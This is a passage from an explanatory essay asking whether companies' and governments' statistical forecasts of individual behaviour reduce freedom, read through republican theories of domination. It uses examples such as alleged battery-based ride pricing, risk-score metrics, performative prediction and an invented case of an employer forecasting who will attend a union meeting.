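# When accurate AI prediction of individuals becomes domination

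## What prediction and domination mean

Companies and governments use statistical models to forecast what particular people will do, such as which fare a rider will accept, which advertisement a shopper will click, or which person in a police database will commit a crime. Philosophers increasingly ask whether such forecasts can make people less free even when nobody lies to or manipulates them. Much of this work relies on the idea of domination from the republican tradition in political thought, which is named for the Roman republic and its later admirers, not the American party. In that tradition, a person is dominated when somebody else holds uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if the holder never uses it. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, a master, and the relation between slaver and slave remains the clearest example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of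 Philosophy's *Domination* (2018).

### A forecast that nobody used

Ride-hailing is an everyday example. In 2016 Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, told an NPR podcast that the charge left in a rider's phone was one of the strongest predictors of whether the rider would wait for a high fare to fall. He explained that people with less than 5% battery start to worry about getting home and become more willing to pay, according to Quartz's *Uber has pinpointed the moment you're most likely to pay for surge*. He added that "we absolutely don't use that" to raise the price. Uber had the battery reading because its app has to switch into a power-saving mode when the phone runs low, according to WAMC's *This Is Your Brain On Uber* (2016).

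It is disputed whether Uber charges riders more when their phone battery is low. Gioino (2026), in *Uber riders complain they were charged more for paying with Amex cards*, recounts a 2023 test in which the Belgian newspaper *Dernière Heure* requested the same Brussels ride on two phones. The quote was €17.56 on the phone with 12% battery and €16.60 on the one with 84%. Uber updates its fares every few seconds, so one pair of quotes is weak evidence. Uber told Gioino that it does not personalize prices and never sets them by battery level, and both Uber and Lyft had already denied pricing on battery charge in The Markup's *Should Lyft and Uber charge more if your battery is low?* (2025). Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the New York City Council cites a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company who described an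 app that charged more to riders with low batteries, but cautions that public evidence of such pricing is limited. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote different people very different prices for identical trips, but a price gap alone does not show which data produced it.

Suppose, though, that the company's account is true. It is after midnight and a rider's phone is at 4%. The company could forecast with some confidence that this rider would accept double the usual fare, but it charges the usual fare. The rider gets home and never hears about the forecast. They seem to have lost no money or time, and nobody has told them anything false. But they paid the usual fare only because the company chose not to use the forecast. To decide whether the rider has lost anything by depending on that choice, we need to know what a prediction is and what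 freedom is.

### How data about many people becomes a forecast about one

A prediction of an individual is an estimate of how likely one particular person is to make a certain choice or have a certain outcome. The raw material is mostly information about other people. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, sets out the standard method. Picture a large table in which each row stands for a person. Most of the columns hold things an observer can see, such as battery level, hour and distance from home, and a final column holds the outcome of interest, such as whether the person accepted a doubled fare. For every combination of visible features, one can work out what share of the people with that combination had the outcome. That share is the risk score:

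r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The score is the probability that the outcome Y occurs, given that the features X take the values x. The textbook calls this a "statistical lookup table". In its diabetes example, a person who is 1.76 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms gets a score equal to the rate of diabetes among people of that height and weight. Real datasets never contain enough people to fill every cell, because the number of possible combinations of feature values grows exponentially with the number of features. A learning algorithm therefore has to approximate the full table from a limited sample.

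A score of 0.7 for the rider with the dying phone would mean that about seven in ten people who looked the same in the data said yes. The calculation doesn't include this rider's own reasons. It also depends on whose data was used, and a pattern that holds among riders in one city may not hold in another.

The model's owner turns scores into decisions by picking a cut-off and flagging everyone above it. If wrongly flagging someone is as bad as wrongly missing someone, a cut-off of one half minimises mistakes; if false flags are worse, the owner should set it higher. Three measures describe how well the flags work. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 riders would accept a doubled fare and 800 would not. The system flags 250 riders, of whom 150 would accept.

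- The hit rate (also "true positive rate" or "recall") is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate ("false positive rate") is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags all the same: 100 out of 800, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome: 150 out of 250, or 60%.

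Plain accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, is 85% in this example, but a system that never flagged anybody would score 80%. Precision also falls when fewer people would accept. If only 20 of the 1,000 riders would, a system with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would flag 15 people correctly and more than 120 wrongly, so its precision would be only about 11%. Precision shows how often a flagged person was flagged in error, but developers often quote a different figure.

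Another common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures how well a system ranks people and does not depend on a threshold.

### Predicting, being able to act, and acting

The mathematics above assumes that acting on a prediction does not affect the outcome, and this assumption matters a good deal for freedom. In practice, people make predictions to act on them. If a college's model flags a student as likely to drop out and the college then offers help, the student may stay, partly because of the prediction.

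Predicting what someone will do, being able to act on the prediction, and acting on it are therefore three different things. An academic with a copy of the ride data could predict who will tolerate a high fare but does not set fares. A local taxi driver can ask for more money but, as WAMC observes, does not know how much battery the passenger has left. Uber sets its fares and says it has found that battery level predicts who will tolerate a high one. It also says it does not use this finding to raise fares. It does act on other things it has learned about customers. The company told Gioino that it personalizes promotions, for example by sending a discount to someone who has not used the app for a while.

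People who disagree about prediction and freedom are often concerned with different steps. Some object to the forecast because they find it unsettling that a company can guess their next move, while others object to the action, such as being charged more because their phone battery is dying. The republican theory focuses on the step in between, which is the company's ability to act on the forecast.

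### Three theories of freedom

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024), a philosopher whose work did much to revive the republican theory, is concerned with social freedom, which is about how people stand towards one another and what others can do to their choices. He sets aside the metaphysical question of free will, which asks whether people are the true source of their actions, and what he calls ethical freedom, which a person can lose through weakness of will. A perfectly predictable person might still have plenty of social freedom.

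Pettit compares three accounts of when a choice is socially unfree. In all three, only an external hindrance takes freedom away, and it does so even if it is morally justified or the person welcomes it. The accounts disagree about whether the hindrance must come from another agent's control, whether it must block an option completely, and whether the hindered option must be the one the person wanted.

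| Theory | A choice is unfree when | The rider who pays the usual fare |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes: freedom as non-frustration | any obstacle, human or natural, blocks the option the person prefers | Free |
| Berlin: freedom as non-interference | other people deliberately hinder any of the options, wanted or not | Free |
| Republicans: freedom as non-domination | another agent has control over any of the options, used or unused | Unfree, if the company's power over the fare is uncontrolled |

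Thomas Hobbes held that people are free so long as nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, a reply Pettit regards as devastating. Berlin instead required that every option be open to a person, including those the person has no intention of taking.

Pettit thinks this still asks too little. If all the doors are open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, people do as they please only because the doorkeeper lets them. On the republican view, a free choice needs open doors and no doorkeeper. Pettit's historical model is the Roman slave with a kindly master. The chapter's modern parallels are a wife whose husband has legal or customary powers that she lacks, and an employee whom the employer may fire at will. Pettit is arguing for the third theory, but notes a possible link to the second.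 Berlin once wrote that a free person must have room in which they are legally accountable to no one for their movements, and even a doorkeeper who never shuts a door would seem to intrude on that.

Calling a company that holds an unused forecast a doorkeeper in this sense requires further argument, and critics deny that unused power reduces freedom at all.

### Interference, standby control and the eyeball test

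Pettit recognises three ways of interfering with a person's options. Someone can remove an option, replace it with a worse one by attaching a burden or penalty, or misrepresent it by deceiving the person or manipulating how they see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates all three with a bicycle. Crushing the bicycle under a car removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. Telling a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option.

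It is hard to say whether a higher personalized price is interference. A surcharge seems to replace "ride home at the usual fare" with "ride home at double", but only if the rider already had the first option. A seller could answer that the rider had no option until the company quoted a price, so the higher quote is merely a less generous offer. Pettit treats rewards differently from penalties. An offer that a person can refuse adds an option and takes nothing away, so a discount for lapsed customers is not interference. The baseline is much less clear for a fare that changes every few seconds, and the case for calling personalized prices interference is stronger where riders can reasonably count on a common fare.

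Pettit also distinguishes two ways of controlling someone's choice. Control is active when one party hinders an option in advance, or would hinder it if the other person selected it. A guard who would stop anyone taking the left-hand path exercises active control even over walkers who always go right. Under standby (or virtual) control, the controller has not hindered any option but could do so if they wanted to. On the company's account, the rider's case would be standby control. In November 2026 the New York City Council approved a bill that bars businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, Smalley reports. Such a ban doesn't change the price for riders who were already paying the usual fare, but on Pettit's definition it could still matter to their freedom, because the company could no longer raise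 the fare at will.

Such power comes in degrees. It depends on how easily and safely the powerful party could interfere, by what means, and whether the power reflects a lasting imbalance or a temporary advantage, like a mugger's. Because these factors can't realistically be added up across a person's life, Pettit considers the person's status instead of single choices and proposes the eyeball test. Free people can look anyone in the eye because no one's greater power to interfere with them gives them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on reasons rather than feelings, so a timid person with nothing to fear passes it, while a defiant person at another's mercy fails.

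Pettit's account also limits what counts as domination. Free persons need secure control over an adequate range of basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and choice of occupation, but some can still be richer than others. Paying a few euros more for a taxi will rarely give anyone reason to defer to Uber. A police department that can act at its discretion on a forecast about a named resident is a much more plausible source of fear. For the state's own decisions, Pettit adds a "tough-luck" test, which requires that people who lose out can attribute the result to bad luck under a system they control equally with others, and have no grounds to suspect a will that is hostile or indifferent to them.

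### Autonomy and non-domination

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, hold that autonomy requires competence, authentic beliefs and desires, and social circumstances that support them. Unlike non-domination, which concerns the power other people have over a person, autonomy also concerns how that person came to have their desires.

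Domination and diminished agency can each exist without the other. A woman whose country lets her vote only with her husband's permission may have firm, well-considered political views and a husband who always says yes, but her vote still depends on his will. Someone raised in an insular religious community may reach adulthood with the means to leave and nobody stopping them, but know so little about other ways to live that their agency is diminished. Russia's oligarchs can buy football clubs and yachts, but their safety depends on staying in favour with the regime.

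Rubel and colleagues conclude that freedom requires both, a combination they call "ecological non-domination". They object that the republican theory holds people to their choices regardless of how they came to make them. Pettit's category of misrepresentation partly addresses this objection because it includes manipulation, but it does not cover a person whose upbringing has narrowed their values even though no one is now interfering.

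The distinction applies to predictive systems. An app that keeps people hooked with unpredictable rewards threatens their autonomy because it shapes their desires. The rider with 4% battery does not face this threat, because wanting to get home before the phone dies is the rider's own desire and a good reason to pay more. If the forecast makes this rider less free, it must be because the company has power over the fare.

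## Whether being predicted is itself a loss of freedom

Several writers place the loss of freedom earlier than Pettit does, in the forecast itself. The most prominent is Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford. In a 2021 essay, which IE University lists as *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, she argued that part of being human is being able to defy the odds, and that algorithmic forecasts undermine this ability. Her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, traces the theme from ancient oracles to machine learning, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* (2026). Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions through different arguments.

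We can test whether such an argument concerns the forecast or its use by imagining that somebody computes a forecast about a person, locks it in a drawer and never looks at it again. Any harm that remains comes from prediction, rather than from acting on the forecast, announcing it or keeping the ability to use it.

### Véliz on predictability and control

Forecasts about people change what people expect and so what they do, whereas forecasts about the weather do not change the weather. Véliz builds her main argument on this contrast in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of the book.

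1. People are free only while their future is still open. Democracy, for example, exists only when nobody knows beforehand who will win.
2. Forecasts about people tend to pull events towards themselves.
3. So when forecasts about people become more accurate, the forecasters are determining what people will do, not discovering it.
4. Accurate prediction of people is therefore a sign that they are losing their freedom.

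Her extreme case is prison. It is easy to say where someone will be tomorrow if you have locked them up.

The prison example shows that control makes people predictable, but it doesn't follow that predictable people are controlled. We can predict that most office workers will be at their desks next Tuesday, and a good pollster can foresee a landslide because most voters have already made up their minds. Each of those voters could still vote the other way. An election result that everybody predicted can still be democratic, provided nobody fixed it.

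Véliz's claim is more plausible as a hypothesis about trends. If a company's forecasts about its users improve every year, its models may have learned more about them, or the users may have fewer options. A music app that only plays songs like the last one, for example, will get better at guessing the next song. Rising accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Véliz and Green (2026), in *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation that shares the book's title, turn to a different argument, about fairness to individuals. Véliz accepts forecasts about populations, which public health and supply chains depend on. She objects to forecasts about particular people in hiring, grant-making and above all criminal justice:

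1. A fair decision about someone's opportunities treats them as a person who could still turn out either way.
2. A decision-maker who relies on a forecast about that person treats the matter as settled.
3. Such a decision therefore works like a verdict on something the person has not done.

She adds that institutions that work this way are inconsistent, because they blame people for not being responsible enough while denying them opportunities on the grounds that their failure was foreseeable.

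Forecasts about individuals are hard to separate from forecasts about populations, because one person's risk score is itself a rate for a group. A hospital planner and a parole board could use the same table, but the parole board uses it to decide one prisoner's future, whereas an unused score is not a judgment of anyone. Véliz's summary of the problem also includes action, as she finds it crazy that anyone may make a prediction about anyone else and act on it with no liability, limits or regulation.

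Two of her historical examples support this. She says Roman law forbade predicting a person's death because the person often ended up murdered. She also borrows a comparison from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who likened arguing with a tyrant's predictions to arguing with a murderer who announces that the victim will be dead tomorrow. The sensible response is to rescue the victim. A doctor might make the same forecast about a patient without threatening anyone, but the murderer can make it come true.

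Véliz also treats public predictions as "power plays in disguise". When a technology executive declares that everyone will soon use AI for everything, the claim sounds like a description but works as an instruction to buy. This explains announced predictions well, but it doesn't apply to the rider with 4% battery, who was never told of a prediction.

One part of her case does pass the drawer test. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes from the end of the book, she argues that companies would have less interest in surveilling people if they were not trying to predict their lives. Someone has to collect the data before a forecast can be locked away, so any harm from collecting it has already happened. But this is a harm to privacy, and some scholars now use the term "predictive privacy" to cover what other people's data reveal about a person. The harm also varies from case to case. Uber,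 for example, already had its battery readings for another purpose.

### Hildebrandt's incomputable self

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal scholar and philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt (2019) bases her account of the person on the philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" and the "me". The "me" is the self as others see it, which a person absorbs and reflects on. The "I" is the one who reflects, and no description can capture it, because each attempt only produces another "me". People learn who they are from how others address them, and they also resist. Conversation leaves room to resist because language is ambiguous and neither side can be sure what the other expects. A girl whose family calls her the shy one may accept the label, joke about it or join a theatre group.

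From this Hildebrandt develops an argument about machine learning:

1. A person's identity develops as they take up, rework and resist other people's descriptions of them.
2. Any computation of a person's interactions could have been done differently, and each way of doing it yields a different possible identity.
3. Finding one's way among these possibilities is what shapes and feeds a person's agency.
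4. Systems that fix on one computation, and arrange the person's choices around it, reduce the possibilities.
5. Such systems therefore diminish agency, whether or not their inferences are correct.

Hildebrandt's claim that people are "incomputable" is compatible with accurate prediction, because several descriptions of a person can fit the same data. She is not claiming that everything about a person can be calculated except a small inner essence. A rider's late-night journeys might mark them as a customer who doesn't care about price, a nurse on late shifts or someone afraid to walk home alone. Each description could predict equally well that the rider will accept a doubled fare, but the first suggests charging a higher price, the second offering a monthly pass and the third offering a safer pick-up point. Even a perfect forecast of the next ride would not show which description is right.

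The fourth and most important step concerns how inferences are used. Hildebrandt says that manipulation depends on how inferences "reconfigure our environment" because somebody believes them, not on whether they are true. She proposes a form of machine learning that she calls agonistic, in which the people a system will affect help design it, learn its limits and can contest its results.

In her account, however, a prediction can affect people even if nobody ever acts on it. If people see themselves partly through the eyes of others, then someone who knows that a system scores them may begin to think of themselves as the score describes. Hildebrandt notes Arendt's fear that people could lose the capacity to begin something new once they think of human beings as behaving instead of acting. This is a real threat to autonomy, though we would need evidence to know how common it is. It arises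 only when people know or suspect that they are being scored, so it too does not apply to the rider who never hears about the forecast.

### Matsumi and Solove on who writes the future

In *The Prediction Society*, an American law review article, Matsumi and Solove (2025) ask who controls the course of a person's life. They identify four problems with predictions and argue that the law wrongly treats predictions like other inferences, such as a guess at someone's present income.

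- Fossilization. Forecasts learned from past data reinforce the patterns in those data, including unfair ones. Véliz gives the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned a women's football team, because most successful candidates in the previous ten years had been men.
- Unfalsifiability. Privacy laws often let people correct false data about themselves. Nobody can show that a forecast is false before the event is due.
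- Preemptive intervention. Acting on a forecast can make it impossible to learn whether it was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a forecast that they would flee, no one will ever find out whether they would have come to court.
- Self-fulfilling prophecy. A decision that rests on a forecast can help to bring about what it forecast.

Their larger argument can be put in four steps:

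1. People write their own futures by taking up opportunities such as jobs, loans and release from custody.
2. Organisations increasingly hand out these opportunities according to algorithmic forecasts.
3. The people concerned usually cannot disprove the forecasts, and the resulting decisions often remove their chance to do so.
4. Control over people's futures therefore passes from them to the organisations that make and use the forecasts.

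This is the most persuasive of the arguments so far, and it is about decisions. Daniel Solove returns to it in an essay for TeachPrivacy, his training company, about Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The article argues that punishing people in advance would be wrong even if the forecasts were more reliable than a trial. Solove's real-life example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the defendant argued that a risk score had denied him an individualized sentence because it rested on how other people had reoffended. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the trial judge had kept the final say. Solove considers sentencing with such scores worse than the film's system, where the psychics at least saw visions of the accused, because he thinks the scores punish people for crimes that others committed.

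If the forecast stays in a drawer, three of the four problems disappear, because they begin only when somebody acts on it. The fourth, unfalsifiability, remains, but a person has little reason to disprove a forecast that nobody will rely on.

### How a forecast can make itself true

In Véliz's example of a self-fulfilling prediction, an algorithm rates a job applicant as unemployable. Other employers use much the same software or data, so they reject the applicant too. The first company then cites the applicant's unemployment as proof that its algorithm was accurate. But the applicant might have done the job well, and their unemployment shows only that employers who rely on similar forecasts make similar decisions.

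In other cases the forecast changes how the person does. In an invented example, 100 similar bakers each ask a bank for a loan.

1. The bank's model, trained on figures from a bad year, gives each baker a 20% chance of default. The bank refuses anyone above 15%.
2. The bakers borrow from an expensive lender instead. At the bank's interest rate 10 of them would have defaulted. Under the heavier repayments 30 do.
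3. The bank sees these defaults in credit records and retrains its model, which now gives such bakers a 30% chance of default.
4. The bank refuses the next 100 bakers. They also borrow at the higher rate, 30 of them default, and the score stays at 30%.

If the model had started at 10%, the bank would have lent to all of them, 10 would have defaulted, and the score would have stayed at 10%. Both forecasts come true, so the bank cannot tell from its records that it has ended up with the worse one.

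Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this phenomenon a general mathematical form. Where standard machine learning draws its data from one fixed distribution, D, their framework lets the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, the data come from D(θ), and the average error that its owner will really face is

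PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case, such as one baker and whether they defaulted, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on that case. The paper calls this quantity the performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on fresh data would give its owner no reason to change it.

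In the bakers' case, θ is the score. Under D(θ), 10% of bakers default when the score is 15% or less, and 30% default when it is higher, so scores of 10% and 30% are both stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the world responds mildly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably well behaved. The bank's cut-off breaks the first condition, because a small change in the score across 15% flips every decision at once.

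The framework also makes Véliz's prison example precise. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, a correct forecast of an event with probability p has an average error of p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for the bakers who get bank loans and 0.21 for those who don't, so a forecaster who wanted only to be accurate would prefer the bank to lend. But if the expensive loans were so harsh that 95 bakers in 100 defaulted, the average error without bank loans would fall to about 0.05, and the same forecaster would prefer the expensive loans, even though they would ruin nearly every baker. Véliz is therefore right that forecasters can become more accurate by making people easier to predict, but the mathematics doesn't imply that they usually do.

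All of this depends on use. If the bank computed the scores and lent to everyone anyway, D(θ) would be the same for every θ, and the forecast would have no effect on any baker. (Police data can contain similar loops, since officers record more crime where forecasts send them.)

Matsumi and Solove's recommendations partly address traps of this kind. Hildebrandt, who reviewed a draft of their article for Jotwell, an online law journal, reports that they want legislators to write rules specifically for predictions. The rules would require both scientific testing and evaluation grounded in the humanities, set standards for training data, and take context into account. People could escape the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify, and predictions would expire after a set time.

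For the bakers, an expiry date would clear the original 20%, which came from a bad year, but once the bank had retrained its model the new score would be 30% again. A right to escape would help more if enough bakers used it, because their repayments at the ordinary rate would reveal the lower risk. A single baker who appealed would lose, since 30% of similar borrowers do default. Matsumi and Solove acknowledge that individual redress cannot solve society-wide problems. Hildebrandt doubts that institutions will restrain themselves and calls for legislation to create countervailing powers.

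### Hieronymi's happy cases

None of the arguments above shows that a forecast takes away a choice just by being correct, and the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi offers reasons to think that it can't. Her draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026), which is not about AI, criticises an idea with roots in Kant, that people predict and decide from two separate standpoints and cannot properly combine them.

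Hieronymi distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question a person is answering. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose is answering whether she will lose, using evidence such as her opponent's record, while a player who decides to throw the match is answering whether to lose, using reasons for and against losing. Answering one question does not settle the other. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in someone's brain and truthfully announce that they will send the person for a walk at lunchtime. The person now predicts the walk, but the prediction does not make them walk. For the walk to be intentional, the scientists must also bring about a decision to take it.

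Many philosophers conclude that people can't sensibly decide something while they are certain of the answer. Hieronymi disagrees, because certainty is different from being beyond one's control. Suppose a genetic condition gives someone a 30% chance of a fatal illness, and nothing they do will alter the odds. The outcome is uncertain, but it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to fall ill. Her "happy cases" are the reverse. Someone may be certain that they will marry their partner or take a job, because they know what they care about, and it is still up to them. It would be unreasonable for them to skip the decision on the ground that they already know how it will go. Her argument can be stated briefly:

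1. It makes sense to decide something as long as the outcome depends on the decision.
2. An outcome can depend on a decision even if someone is certain which way the decision will go.
3. Certainty about a decision is therefore no obstacle to making it.

One objection is that people in happy cases are certain only because they have already decided. Hieronymi replies with an example about trust. A close friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you believe the friend, though the question is complicated and you haven't yet decided. As you slowly come to see the reasons for adopting, you don't need to suspend your belief in the forecast. If anything, it grows stronger, since the friend evidently knows you well. Another objection is that deciding requires an open future. Hieronymi answers that the future needs to be open only in the sense that it depends on the decision. Someone who chooses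 to reassure a frightened child doesn't have to picture a future in which they refuse.

If a person can be certain what they will choose and still choose it, a stranger's secret certainty is even less likely to prevent the choice. Even if the company knew for certain that the rider would pay double, the rider would still weigh the money against a long walk in the dark, and the prediction would be right because of what the rider decided.

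Hieronymi shows that people can still choose when their choices are predicted, but she does not address who sets their options. A victim who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also makes a predictable choice, from options the robber has set.

### Why friends' predictions seem harmless

Friends often predict each other's behaviour, such as what the other will order or which invitation they will turn down, and people rarely mind. If prediction alone took away freedom, close friends would make each other less free.

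Critics can reply that a friend predicts differently from a statistical model. Hieronymi's best friend forecasts your decision because she knows how you reason, while a model may use no information about your reasons and rely on what other people with low batteries did. Solove's TeachPrivacy essay cites the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who argues that using such systems means treating people as patterns of behaviour without asking about their intentions and motives. That may be disrespectful, especially in a courtroom, but it is hard to see how the method affects freedom. A shopkeeper who orders extra umbrellas because customers buy them in the rain doesn't make any customer less free, even though she knows nothing of their reasons.

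Other differences matter more. You told your friend most of what she knows about you, and you can predict her about as well as she predicts you. She also has little power to use what she knows against you. If she became your landlord and could work out the highest rent you would pay before moving, you would be less comfortable with her knowing you so well, even if her predictions were no more accurate.

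### Perfect prediction and the manipulation argument

Philosophers of free will have a related dispute about prediction. In a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, a goddess wants a man to perform a certain act in thirty years. Using her knowledge of the complete state of the world and all its laws, she assembles a zygote that will grow into a man who reflects in the ordinary way and decides to do it. Many people feel that he is not responsible for the act. Defenders of the manipulation argument say that everyone in a deterministic world is in the same position, because the past and the laws of nature settle their decisions too.

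One reply is that the goddess needs perfect prediction, not determinism. In a deterministic world too complex for anyone to calculate, she could make a zygote but could not design it to produce a particular act. If the world involved some chance but she somehow knew how everything would turn out, she could carry out her plan just as well. On this reply, the man seems to be a tool because someone foresaw his decision and arranged for it, and determinism alone involves no such person.

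Besides foreseeing the act, the goddess has the power to make the man and intends to use him, so this example may not support Véliz. A second goddess who foresaw the same act but did nothing would be like a well-informed friend.

Everyday manipulation needs far less foresight. A fraudster who sends a million emails can live off the few people who reply. Better forecasts make manipulation easier and more precise, so the accuracy of real systems matters. But even a very good forecast may fail at the moment of choice. In Spielberg's *Minority Report*, conspirators get a man to pose as the killer of the hero's son so that the hero will want to murder him. The hero comes close but changes his mind, and the man dies when the gun goes off in a scuffle. The psychics had foreseen the death but not the hero's state of mind.

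### Forecasts that people can defy

A person who learns of a forecast can try to prove it wrong. Suppose a woman decides to walk to work if a machine announces that she will take the bus, and to take the bus if it announces that she will walk. Neither announcement can come true, however powerful the machine is, but an unannounced forecast could still be perfectly accurate. In Philip K. Dick's 1956 story, on which the film draws, the psychics produce three reports about the hero. In the first he commits a murder, in the second he reads the first report and changes his mind, and the third contains his final decision.

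Véliz encourages this response and calls predictions "invitations for defiance". Before their 1971 title fight, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest. By her account, the boast made Frazier fight harder, and he won. The example fits poorly with her claim that forecasts about people make the predicted outcome more likely, since this one had the opposite effect. If people can defy a forecast, it has not by itself taken away their freedom.

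Some people, however, will use a forecast as an excuse instead of defying it. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who expects that he will eventually betray a friend's secret and so tells it now, while there is something to gain. She thinks he reasons badly, because he acts on the very motives that he would reject if he could rely on himself. An app that tells its users they will probably abandon their diet might tempt them into the same reasoning. Defiance is also not always wise. Hieronymi recommends it to Oedipus, who never wavered in his resolve not to kill his father, but someone who knows that they never finish book reviews on time would do better to decline the next one.

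Defying a forecast can also mean giving up something you want. The rider with 4% battery could prove the company wrong by refusing the doubled fare and walking home at midnight, but they would lose the ride just to make a point. A person who always did the opposite of what a machine predicted would still be letting its predictions determine what they did.

The most important limit is that people can defy only the forecasts they know about. Job applicants do not usually see their scores, and our rider never learns that a forecast exists. A forecast locked in a drawer does them no harm if the drawer is never opened. But the company can open the drawer, and the rider has no say over when it does.

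## How power to act on a prediction can dominate without being used

The rider with the dying phone pays the usual fare only as long as the company chooses not to act on its prediction. Republican theorists think this dependence is already a loss of freedom. Pettit (2026) explains why in *Domination and Subordination* with the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but happens to allow such speech at election time. The worker can then say what they like, but only with the employer's permission, so Pettit says they have latitude of speech but not liberty.

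That employer can wait and see, because political speech is easy to notice and a dismissal can follow it. Forecasts become useful to a controller who wants to stop a choice before anyone makes it and can't afford to obstruct everybody. Applied to such a controller, the republican argument runs as follows:

1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody else can hinder any of its options at will.
2. To control a choice, it is enough to hinder the people who are about to take the option the controller dislikes.
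3. Without a forecast, the controller learns who they are too late, and must either burden everyone or let most of them go ahead.
4. With a forecast, the controller can pick them out beforehand, hinder them and leave everybody else alone.
5. Everybody else then does as they please, but only because the controller expects them to choose something it can accept.
6. If nothing checks the controller, everyone's choice therefore depends on its will, including the choices of people it never touches.

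Under Pettit's definitions, a controller that already screens people in this way has active control over all of them, because it would hinder anyone whose forecast changed. The argument also applies to standby control, where the controller has no such policy but holds the forecast and could adopt one tomorrow, as the ride-hailing company could.

### Ten thousand employees and one meeting

An invented example shows how much effort a forecast can save a controller. An employer has 10,000 staff, and 500 of them would go to the first meeting of a new union if nothing prevented them. The employer would rather they stayed away. It can keep people from attending by putting them on the late shift that evening, but it can change only 1,000 shifts. No law forbids this, and the employer lies to nobody.

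If the employer has no idea who wants to attend, it can only move 1,000 people at random. A forecast with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 475 of the 500 who would attend and 475 of the 9,500 who would not. The employer would then change 950 people's shifts and leave 9,050 people alone. With rates of 99% and 1%, it would change only 590 people's shifts.

| How the employer chooses | Staff moved to the late shift | Would-be attenders among them | People who still attend |
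|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | about 50 | about 450 |
| Hit rate 95%, false alarms 5% | 950 | 475 | 25 |
| Hit rate 99%, false alarms 1% | 590 | 495 | 5 |

To keep 475 would-be attenders away by picking workers at random, the employer would have to change the shifts of about 9,500 people, nearly its whole workforce. That would cost too much, and everyone would notice. With the better of the two forecasts, the employer would use less than 60% of its budgeted shift changes, and could use the remaining 410 to obstruct some other choice it dislikes.

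A more accurate forecast gives the employer more control over who attends the union meeting while giving fewer people a reason to complain. Somebody who wants to attend faces a 10% risk of the late shift under random assignment, 95% with the weaker forecast and 99% with the stronger one. For somebody with no interest in the union, the risk falls from 10% to 5% and then to 1%. Half of the 950 people the employer moves under the weaker forecast had no plans to attend and lose only an ordinary evening. The organisers see 25 people in the hall and may conclude that hardly anybody wants a union.

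A threat could also keep people away, and Pettit counts a credible threat to hinder an option as interference in its own right. But a threat works only on people who hear it, and they may protest, sue or tell a journalist. An employer that acts on forecasts doesn't have to announce anything.

The three theories of freedom differ widely on how many people are unfree under the weaker forecast. For Hobbes, 475 are unfree, because the employer blocked the option they preferred. Berlin would also count the 475 who lost the option of going but had no wish to go, for a total of 950. On Pettit's account all 10,000 are unfree in this choice, because the employer could have moved any of them. It left 9,050 alone only because it expected them to stay at home, and it was wrong about 25 of them, who were therefore able to attend.

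The forecast adds domination even though the employer could already put any named person on the late shift. Without the forecast, the employer could not use that power to decide whether the meeting succeeded, because it could not tell which people mattered. Pettit holds that power is more dominating the more easily and safely its holder can interfere, and the forecast makes this interference much easier and safer.

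If staff suspect that the employer is forecasting, its influence may spread beyond the meeting. If the model relies on who eats lunch with whom, anyone who wants to avoid late shifts has a reason not to sit with the organisers, whatever they think of unions. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a milder adjustment, in which a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. He is worried about his partner finding out, not about displeasing the advertiser, so his case shows adaptation to tracking more than domination. A worker who changes tables to look harmless has good reason to defer to the employer's power, and is doing so.

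### Black and Jones

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) gives an example of someone who controls a choice by predicting it. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will step in with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

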